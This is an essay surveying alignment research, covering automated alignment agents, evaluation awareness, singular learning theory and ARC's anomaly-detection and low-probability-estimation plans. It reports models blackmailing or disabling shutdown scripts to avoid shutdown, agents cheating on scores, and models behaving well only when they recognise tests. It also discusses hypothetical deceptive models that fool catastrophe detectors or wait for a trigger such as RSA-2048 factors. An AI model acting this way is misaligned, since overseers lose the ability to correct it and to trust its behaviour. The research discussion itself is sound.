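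Companies now have plenty of evidence from their own models that alignment can progress without a theory of deep learning. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that "simple interventions are very effective". In early 2025, most leading models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic responded with some extra training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for its reward models. Leike reports that the rate of this kind of misbehaviour has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

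The computer scientist Boaz Barak also doubts that alignment is missing "one clever idea". In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argues that researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments. But he doesn't think current methods are good enough. Models still lie, cheat on tasks and give in to adversarial prompts, and he thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the growing stakes.

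### Judging interpretability by concrete tasks

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts with a real safety goal, such as catching a model that is secretly pursuing its own aims, and chooses a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on today's models. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to discover it.

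The team changed its approach partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reproduced a network's activity and how few parts they needed to do so. These scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what the improvement was good for. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that a classifier built on these parts would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but it mostly didn't.

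They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

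The team says it would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if the method verifiably worked. But it holds work on toy models and tiny language models to a higher standard, because the findings may be peculiar to small models. Most experiments in the theory programs use models like these. The attempt to remove style bias from a nine-billion-parameter reward model comes closer to what the team wants, since it addressed a real fault and could be compared with simpler methods.

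One reader objected that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way. The reader argued that Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, and would have had even less chance of doing so if he had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to keep doing it. But it thinks that too many already choose such work because they enjoy it, and that powerful AI may arrive soon. The team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise, whereas ARC has worked on heuristic explanations since 2022 and is still studying random networks.

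Work on the failures of current models may also help with those of future ones. A commenter on *PSA*, an essay complaining that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, points out that people who make today's products more honest are learning how to supervise stronger models.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

The best recent evidence for working without a theory comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run agents that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the procedure was as follows:

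1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A separate monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. Each approved method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. An evaluator scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it. They then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

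The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model behaves well on 40% of tests before training and on 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these scores across three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

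| Failure | Behaviour the tests penalise | Gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | Stating what the model knows is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer | 60% |
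| Privacy violation | Revealing or misusing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer to agree with the user | 26% |

Leading methods also improved results for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. They usually helped in Petri, an automated audit in which another AI system tries over several turns to draw out bad behaviour. None of this required an account of how the training changed the network. The agents mostly adapted methods from the literature and trained each model on a selection of its own answers.

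For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. Training on these examples closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 used Petri to guide its choices, so the score may overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues did not check in any of their experiments whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

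The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score through random variation. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

Other automated methods have had similar success. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that an agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Abstractive red-teaming, a 2026 auditing method described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model act out of character.

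### What a good score leaves open

All of these methods need a test that shows the failure. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The company's researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When they subtracted a direction in the network's activations associated with this awareness while the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

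The DeepMind team uses this as its leading example of pragmatic interpretability. Anthropic's researchers repaired a broken test with activation steering, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. But the example also supports the theorists, because Anthropic could learn very little from a perfect score about how the model would behave when it did not think it was being tested. The 8% is also uncertain, since the steering direction might include something that causes misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team doubts that it did here.

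Leike thinks models' awareness of being tested explains only a small part of the progress in 2025. For the next major model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed training data that had been causing much of it, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. He is more worried about models whose work people can no longer understand. He writes that improving them would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

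Some failures have no test because nobody has thought of them. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. Anthropic has investigated three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report when they warn about dangerous failures that no benchmark covers.

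These incidents don't show that developers need a theory of deep learning. OpenAI responded with ordinary engineering precautions, restricting its models' network access and permissions and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. In *Import AI 461*, Jack Clark thinks the industry has learned to notice such failures and work on them. He considers this roughly fine for today's systems, but doesn't think it will be enough once AI systems build large parts of their successors.

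Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of failures too rare to observe, so that automated researchers can train models to avoid them. ARC is working on the same problem, and if it succeeds, even the best theory-free methods could use its results.

A developer may also have to decide whether a model is safe before it exists. OpenAI called for "extreme caution" in September 2026 and promised to hold back further scaling if necessary. Safety-critical industries make such decisions with safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers can't test a model before they train it, so the argument has to rely on evidence from earlier models and a reason to expect the new one to behave similarly. Resolution doubts that the laboratories'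 empirical work can provide such a reason before someone trains a superintelligence. Strong containment could support part of the argument, but OpenAI's incident shows that containment can fail.

### Theory as a backup plan

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks current models are mostly well aligned but that the hard part may still be to come. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he uses a scale on which alignment might be about as difficult as inventing the steam engine, the Apollo programme, or something harder still. He expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect. But the misaligned models caught so far were easy to catch, often because their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning. He worries most about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, which companies have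 barely begun to do.

Like the theorists, Hubinger wants researchers to predict how a training method will generalise before they use it. He expects much of the necessary understanding to come from experiments on models deliberately given known faults. He also recommends influence functions, which researchers in the singular learning theory program have been trying to improve.

Paul Christiano, who recently returned to ARC as executive director, calls its approach the most promising single backup plan if more conventional methods break down. He puts the chance that they will break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30%. If developers penalise bad behaviour, he argues, they may get models that still pursue reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. Different methods could also fail together. For example, many monitoring methods rely on people recognising harmful behaviour when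 someone points it out, and would all stop working once people can no longer do so.

In that case, slowing AI development might give researchers extra months or years, but he doubts it would give them decades. They would be busy with immediate threats and have little attention for a new approach, so he thinks someone should prepare one now. He doesn't expect watching current methods fail to help much, because a model that tries to break into a company's systems to improve its score already shows the basic problem. A more capable model could do the same thing to a government.

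Christiano gives ARC only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks most alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods. He estimates a 70 to 80% chance that conventional methods won't break down before AI is broadly superhuman, although developers could still apply them badly.

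## Whether the mathematics describes networks as they are trained

A backup plan for alignment has to apply to the networks that companies train, but the theorems behind three of the programs cover simpler cases. Singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner with unlimited data, ARC's best results are for networks with random weights, and the natural latents theorem applies to two agents that make identical predictions. Shard theory has no theorems to compare with trained networks.

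### Gradient descent and Bayesian learning

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes SLT as exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly" for SGD.

In November 2023 Joar Skalse published a detailed critique of the theory, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, but he did not object to this mismatch. He relied on earlier results suggesting that training a network is much like drawing random sets of weights until a set fits the data. Keeping only the draws that fit is a very slow form of Bayesian learning, so if the resemblance is close, SLT's conclusions should roughly carry over to trained networks.

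His main objection was about generalisation. A large network could fit its training data with many functions that do badly on new inputs, yet it usually finds one that does well. To explain this, a theory has to show that networks favour simple functions. SLT shows that Bayesian learners favour a low λ, and Skalse argued that this could be something quite different. His example has 15 parameters:

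f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with answer 1. The functions f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit this example, and most people would call the first simpler. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower λ, because more of the parameters can vary freely around it.

The arithmetic is not quite right. Each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ whichever power of x is the true function, so λ is 5/2 for all five powers. Only the smaller logarithmic factor, which appears where lines of perfect settings cross, favours x⁴. But the point still holds, as Lau and colleagues' example of the random lookup table with a low λ correctly shows.

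Daniel Murfet replied that he thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He agreed that it did not explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, and said he had met people who wrongly believed it did. He now thought the theory's value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

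Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, defended the theory's relevance to generalisation. With n examples, a Bayesian learner's average error on new data approaches λ/n. Skalse responded to results of this kind by arguing that almost any reasonable learner does well with unlimited data, and that the puzzle is why networks do well with little data.

Murfet's concession matters for alignment because a developer wants to know which of several functions a network will learn, and can't use SLT to predict this without measuring λ for each function.

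The resemblance between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling is also less clear than Skalse suggested. Murfet told him he thought the gap between the two was bigger. Another commenter pointed out that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists. The commenter thought only a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling could explain this. Skalse replied that a Bayesian sampler would sometimes memorise too, and asked whether the observed frequency was far from the predicted one.

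That frequency is the right thing to measure. Wang and Murfet's bracket classifiers hint at what such a test might show. Given enough examples, a Bayesian learner would almost always pick the simpler rule, unless the two rules had nearly equal LLCs. However, the trained models did not all learn the same rule.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a partial theoretical reason for the resemblance. It shows that gradient descent with a small learning rate and added random noise drifts among the perfect solutions towards the more singular ones, which a Bayesian learner also favours. The drift becomes extremely strong near those solutions. But the result requires a very smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks. It also assumes added noise, whereas the noise in ordinary SGD comes from the choice of batch and can vanish where a network fits every example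 perfectly.

Smoothness makes a difference. Skalse gives the example of two parameters x and y with loss min(|x|, |y|). The loss is zero along two lines that cross at (0, 0), the most singular point. A random walk on this loss spends most of its time elsewhere on the lines, because the low-loss region is no wider at the crossing.

### How much data is enough

Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, doubts that the free energy formula would describe real networks even if they were perfect Bayesian learners. The formula becomes exact as the number of examples grows while the network stays the same size. He argues that, in the worst case, the number of examples this takes is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

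He also argues that singularities are fragile. Suppose the excess loss around a solution is w⁴, so λ = 1/4, and a small imperfection in the architecture changes it to w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term is larger for very small w, so the true λ is now 1/2. But the second term dominates only when the tolerance is below about 10⁻⁸, which a learner reaches after roughly 100 million examples. Until then, the learner behaves as if λ were still 1/4.

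In this example, the theorem gives the wrong number for most practical purposes, but a measurement at the right scale would give a useful one. Vaintrob thinks the problem is often worse in real networks, because they have no clean gap between directions that matter and directions that don't. His evidence is that when a network's weight matrix is broken into separate patterns ranked by strength, the strengths fall off gradually, roughly as the rank to the power −0.3 to −0.5. SLT needs some strengths to be zero and the rest to be well above zero. He finds that if one treats the weak ones as zero, the theory gives the wrong value even for the rate at which free energy grows with data.

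His other example is again modular addition. A different theory, which physicists developed for systems with very many interacting parts, correctly predicts the free energy of wide networks trained on this task. In that theory, each neuron is like a random draw from a fixed distribution, and no one singular solution determines the result.

Vaintrob admires Timaeus's experiments, including the work on susceptibilities. But he points out that a susceptibility is a general quantity from statistical physics, and measuring one does not require SLT to be right. If so, the experiments can succeed without confirming the theory. The tools might still be useful, but developers would lose the theoretical reason to expect them to keep working on larger models.

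Murfet had told Skalse that theory alone could not settle how much data was enough for the formula to apply. The formula had worked surprisingly well with little data in the six-feature network, but he considered it an open question whether it could be used for large language models.

### Whether the estimates are accurate

The LLC is useful only if the random walk measures it correctly. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates for deep linear networks with the lowest possible λ for each network, but the LLC at a given solution can be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, used newer mathematics to construct solutions whose exact LLC they knew. They then tested five versions of the random walk on networks of up to 100 million parameters.

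Every version could give accurate averages at some step size, but with plain SGLD a large share of the runs broke down at those step sizes. Versions that adapt the step to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also more often ranked solutions correctly by complexity, which is what matters when a researcher tracks changes during training.

The errors also depended on the solution. Plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most singular solutions. It was accurate at more typical ones, where the adaptive versions overestimated the LLC. This is a problem for monitoring because the bias could change as training moves a network from one kind of solution to another. Hitchcock and Hoogland could check typical solutions only in networks of about 10,000 parameters, because calculating their exact LLC takes so much computation.

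Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried a small language model, for which nobody knows the true values. One adaptive version of SGLD gave consistent results and failed obviously when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number with no warning. They treat SGLD's success on deep linear networks as an open theoretical problem, because the existing proofs that it converges make assumptions that are false for those networks.

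Practical choices also move the estimate away from the theory. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) explains that researchers have found temperatures other than Watanabe's more convenient because the walk behaves better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) multiplied the rise in loss by a factor of 30, chosen from a sweep of settings. Watanabe's criterion would give a factor of about 72,000 for a million examples. With a factor of 30, an estimate of 60 means the walk raised the loss by 2 on average, compared with 0.0008 at 72,000. λ is defined in the limit where this rise goes to zero.

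Settings for estimating the learning coefficient that work on one network can fail on another. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 157 ± 57 for a whole small network, using settings carried over from a different version of the network. A separate estimate for one block of the same network was much steadier, at 147 ± 2. The estimate for a single inactive neuron was negative, which is impossible for a true learning coefficient.

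For a model with a billion parameters, there is no exact value of λ to compare estimates with. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* gives an algorithm that always finds λ for a polynomial, but only one with two variables. The best available check is whether the estimates follow something else that researchers can measure. In Ji and colleagues' bracket study, over the whole of training, the estimates from the wide-ranging random walk had a raw correlation of 0.75 with the model's ability to track open brackets. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was 0.05. The estimates followed a slow trend, but a developer monitoring a training run needs to detect recent changes.

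### From random weights to trained ones

ARC's method beats sampling on wide networks with random weights because the overall behavior of such networks is predictable. Each neuron adds up hundreds of small, nearly unrelated contributions, and sums like this closely follow a bell curve. Cumulant propagation starts from the bell curve and corrects for the largest departures from it.

Training can make the contributions depend on one another. Suppose three neurons each output 1 or −1 equally often, and training has made the third equal to the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so every covariance between them is zero. But all three output 1 a quarter of the time, and they would do so only an eighth of the time if all three were independent. This dependence appears only in a third-order cumulant. If there were ten neurons, with the tenth equal to the product of the other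 nine, the dependence would appear only in a tenth-order cumulant.

The "advice" for the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimator would have to identify the few such cumulants that matter. ARC suggests that the advice could describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The estimator could then treat the trained network much as it treats a random one. ARC does not think this works quite as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights and then use the result. The structure that matters would then be in the scrambled weights.

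ARC has tried one case with some training in it. In 2025 ARC reported "substantial progress" on networks with two layers, in which the first layer's weights are random and gradient descent trains only the second. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here. The alternative goes as follows:

1. Approximate the network's output, before the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs.
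2. Supply the polynomial's coefficients as advice. They are short enough if the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator is competing with.
3. Write each cumulant of the output as an infinite sum of products of these coefficients.
4. Add up enough of the sum to estimate the average output.

ARC believes an observer could learn the coefficients alongside SGD. The last step was unsolved, because brute force is fast enough only if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. Otherwise, the estimator needs a method for identifying terms it can ignore. ARC calls this a fairly narrow setting and expects that the algorithm could be slower than sampling in practice.

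In June 2026, ARC still did not fully understand any non-trivial example of the general step of turning structure in trained weights into advice.

### What an explanation may take for granted

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of its agenda. His biggest worry was about facts that a network picks up from its data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why there was a president of that name. An explanation of the network's behaviour has to accept this as a brute fact, but if the explanation may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for detecting deception.

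ARC planned at the time to score explanations and have an automated search focus its limited resources on the most important parts. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could design the score. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. If the score rewarded deeper explanations, the search might use up its resources finding that gravity explains both and never reach the facts about deception, but if it didn't, the search might leave the deception unexplained.

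In 2026 an ARC researcher who had returned to the organisation replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to take facts as given only when they describe the outside world. For example, the rules of chess and the weights of two chess-playing networks determine how much losing a queen lowers one network's chance of beating the other, so the estimator should be able to deduce this more accurately than someone who plays out a number of games. ARC would take as given that "Obama" follows "Barack", because this is a simple fact about the data. The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favours simple facts would not select it as a starting point.

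The reply removes the need to decide which parts of the computation deserve an explanation. It also makes the plan easier to refute, since ARC can no longer dismiss a failure on a chess network as a brute fact about the world. But ARC now has to explain far more, and the researcher accepts that this moves the difficulty to the earlier steps, such as turning structure into advice.

### Why the finished weights may not be enough

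ARC plans to build its explanation during training because a finished program can be scrambled so that its code hides how it works. Nobody has shown that gradient descent scrambles networks in this way, but ARC wants a method that would work even if it did.

An observer of training can also know things that no one could prove from the finished weights. ARC imagines a training algorithm that tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output is extreme. The observer saw the search and can report that the weights were selected for being unusual, but no short argument from the weights alone would establish this, so the estimator has to rely on the observer's report. ARC accepts this because its conjecture already requires the observer's explanations to give accurate estimates on average over training runs.

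Matolcsi raised the practical difficulty that companies often build a new product by further training a model they trained earlier. If no observer was present for the original training, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

### When two minds disagree

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem allows for latents that are only roughly natural, but it assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to what they observe. Two trained networks never meet this condition, and neither will a person and an AI system.

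The conclusion still holds if the two models disagree slightly. Suppose Alice's and Bob's probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point. In Alice's model, she can work out her latent from X₁ or from X₂ and always get the same answer, so in Bob's model the two answers must match at least 99% of the time. The answers are independent in Bob's model once his latent is fixed, so they can match that often only if each is nearly always the same for a given value of his latent. In Bob's model, someone who knows his latent can therefore guess Alice's correctly at least 99% of the time.

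The remaining 1% could be a serious problem. Alice and Bob might agree about everyday situations but disagree completely about rare ones, so their concepts could differ in the unfamiliar situations where a developer most needs them to match.

Large differences in knowledge are harder to handle. Suppose Alice knows that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, but Bob believes that every flip is fair. Bob then sees the two batches of flips as unrelated, so he needs no latent to connect them, and nothing in his model has to correspond to the bias. If Alice is the AI system and Bob is the person overseeing it, the system can have a natural concept that no human concept captures.

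The opposite case is more encouraging, where the AI system knows everything the person does and has also inspected the coin. The system no longer needs a latent for the bias, because it already knows the value. But if its predictions before the inspection matched the person's, the theorem still applies to its latent and its extra knowledge combined, and together they determine the human concept. The system's knowledge therefore contains the concept, even if researchers cannot extract it.

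### Results that would settle the question

The most direct test of SLT would use networks that can solve a task in two ways, as the bracket classifiers can. Researchers would measure the loss and LLC of each solution, predict how often ordinary training should reach each one at several dataset sizes, and then train hundreds of networks. If the frequencies matched the predictions, the Bayesian idealisation would be good enough to predict which solution training reaches. If they consistently differed, and the estimates were accurate enough to rule out measurement error, then SGD would favour some solutions for reasons that SLT leaves out.

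ARC would need to beat sampling on networks in which every layer is trained. Matolcsi said he would change his mind about part of the agenda if one method explained several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Success on a single task would count for less, because researchers might have tailored the method to it. The matching sampling principle would be false if an ordinary training run produced a network whose average output provably had no usable explanation.

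To test the theory of natural latents, researchers could find a variable in a small model that passes the tests of mediation and redundancy, then try to compute it from the internal activity of a much more capable model trained on different data. The most important inputs are those on which the two models' predictions differ. If researchers could still recover the variable on those inputs with a reasonable amount of computation, the theory's assumption of identical predictions would be a harmless simplification.

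## Whether understanding a network would make it safe

A correct theory of trained networks would not by itself make any network safe. A developer would still have to recognise bad outcomes and choose what the model should aim for. The four programs have worked much less on these problems than on their theories.

### A detector that a model can fool

ARC wants to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic, so somebody has to supply a program that recognises a catastrophe. ARC calls this program a catastrophe detector and suggests building one from a group of GPT-5 models that investigate the model's outputs together. Training would then be adversarial, with one process searching for the kinds of input that trigger the detector most often and another adjusting the model to trigger it less.

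A model smarter than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts. ARC's estimate would then be accurate but useless, because the detector would almost never flag an output. Training the model to lower the estimate could teach it to fool the detector. Giving the detector much more time to run would help, but it might then be too slow to check every output once the model is deployed.

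ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which checks whether a reassuring output has its usual cause. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) introduces the problem with a diamond in a vault. Suppose an AI system guards the diamond and its developers see only what the cameras show. ARC's plan would go roughly as follows:

1. Make the cameras good enough that the AI can fool them only by deliberately planning to.
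2. During training, build an explanation of why the cameras keep showing the diamond. If nobody tampers with the cameras in training, the explanation depends on the diamond really being there.
3. In use, raise a second alarm whenever the cameras show the diamond for some other reason.
4. Train the AI to make both alarms rare.

Let C be 1 if the cameras show that the diamond is gone, and A be 1 if they show the diamond for an unusual reason. Training then minimises the average of max(C, A).

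| What happens | Cameras show | C | A should be | max(C, A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The door stays locked | Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty vault | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The AI lets the thief in and plays the cameras an old recording | Diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The AI stops the thief in a way never seen in training | Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mark Xu, who worked on the idea with Christiano, gave two reasons on AXRP in 2023 for checking a model's reasoning as well as its effects. A model has to form a plan to kill everyone before carrying it out, so a developer who detects the unusual reasoning may be able to stop it in time. The model could also kill everyone without any sensor ever showing it.

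In ARC's June 2026 overview, one of its researchers writes that MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The researcher can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues are still optimistic. MAD is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models perform well at all. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that finding explanations is probably the main bottleneck. Working on explanations first is sensible, but ARC could then prove the matching sampling principle and still have no defence against a model that fools the detector.

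*MAD Agenda*, on a personal website about mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), sets out to propose precise conjectures that researchers could prove or refute. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that anomaly detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. They think such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before they are used when the stakes are high.

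### What counts as an unusual reason

David Matolcsi criticised ARC's plans in a series of posts that ARC recommends to readers. He doubts that MAD could distinguish tampering from honest behaviour in a new situation. Suppose robbers attack the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, something that never appeared in training, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a case this strange might set off a false alarm, but he expected false alarms even when a robber brought an unfamiliar kind of drill. They couldn't settle the disagreement because there was no algorithm to test.

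ARC's proposed solution relied on half-finished tampering leaving contradictory evidence. If the AI plans to doctor two cameras but doctors only one, that camera shows the diamond and the other shows an empty vault. If the AI skips part of an honest plan, such as locking the door, a thief may take the diamond, but the cameras still agree. A developer could therefore use a model to predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and look for contradictions.

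Matolcsi thinks this is clever but sees several problems:

- A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ possible parts to check, though he expects that some efficient search would probably work.
- The AI might hire people to do the tampering. Removing part of the hiring plan could simply make the whole scheme fail, with no contradiction between the cameras.
- A robber might be tampering with the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Removing half of the defence would make the cameras disagree, so the honest AI would look guilty. ARC accepted this objection and had no answer to it.

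He also couldn't see how the idea related to heuristic explanations. ARC hoped to remove parts of the explanation rather than physical actions, but had not worked out how.

His objection about deceptive alignment is harder to answer. In one sense, a deceptive model behaves well in training and later betrays its developers for the same reason, which is to gain power. MAD could miss the betrayal under a broad definition of "the usual reason" and flag too much honest behaviour under a narrow one. A sufficiently detailed explanation might help, since the model behaves well when it expects to be caught and betrays people when it doesn't. But MAD would have to detect that change in belief without also flagging the new beliefs an honest model forms in new situations.

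ARC researchers replied in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in the series. One listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most. They thought the best case for ARC's work was that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the plans for MAD changed. In 2026, another researcher addressed the possibility that the AI guarding the vault might build a second AI to do the job. The first AI would not know whether the second was aligned either, and ARC does not promise to solve that problem for it. ARC aims to align the systems people build with current methods, and would then offer those systems the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers.

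### When the catastrophe depends on the input

Matolcsi also objects to low-probability estimation (LPE). Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled messages. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. But if the same people tend to write messages with all three, the chance could be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times greater. The correlation depends on how people write, so the model's weights may contain no information about it.

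ARC answered that its estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi found this reasonable, but thought it made LPE much less useful for predicting everyday misbehaviour, because a model may not know how often users will provoke it. A scheming model probably does have some expectation of when its opportunity will come, but reading that expectation from the model is much the same as reading any other belief it wants to hide, which is the problem ARC started with. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what else "as good as the model's own knowledge" could mean, and says he still can't explain it.

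Developers could instead use LPE only as a training signal, not as a measure of the true risk. They would search for kinds of input on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is high, then train the model to lower it. Matolcsi finds this more promising but doubts that anyone could describe the right kinds of input without already knowing an example.

Christiano's example of RSA-2048 shows how bad this problem could be. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the correct factors, which it could check with a single multiplication, and then try to seize power. A random guess at a factor has less than a one in 10³⁰⁰ chance of being correct, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training. ARC therefore wants to include kinds of input that nobody can generate, such as "messages containing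 the factors of RSA-2048". According to Matolcsi, it had no method for this when he wrote. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the researcher worried about false alarms also listed this loss of the training signal among the most serious objections.

Matolcsi also doubts that LPE can work on ordinary language models. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words and estimating the chance that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". He considers this estimate impossible because a story could reach that ending in so many ways. ARC has since estimated the probabilities of rare events in random networks, but those events are far simpler, since each is a single neuron crossing a threshold.

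### Choosing what to aim for

A model that recognises and avoids catastrophes could still pursue the wrong goals, so ARC's pipeline also needs someone to supply a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or their effects on the world. ARC's overview says that ARC has spent very little time on this recently. Its author doubts that a short list of rules could capture morality and would rather have the AI defer to people. The AI would keep its user safe and help them learn, guided by what they want now, and leave harder questions to the person they later become.

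The AI could influence that later judgement, though, either by making the world better or by only making the user believe it is better. The second possibility is the same problem as the tampered camera, with the user's opinion as the sensor. MAD might help here too if it worked. The author suspects that ARC's tools could train a model to defer in this way if they work at all, but doesn't expect that anyone can test this for years.

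Singular learning theory has a similar gap, which fits Resolution's distinction between knobs and settings. The theory might show developers when to intervene in training, but not how the model should behave. Patterning also requires someone to choose the change it should produce. When researchers used it to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, their target did not protect harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and the model became much worse at judging them.

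Resolution proposes to get the settings from scalable oversight, a group of methods, such as debate, in which AI systems help people supervise work that is too difficult to judge alone. Learning theory would help in return by showing which rules of thumb a model is likely to learn from this supervision and which periods of training matter most. Developers could then use their limited supervision where it has the most effect.

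This division of labour is sensible, but the result could still be bad even if each part works. If the judges in a debate prefer persuasive answers to true ones, better control over training would help developers build that preference into the model. Resolution accepts that it knows of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

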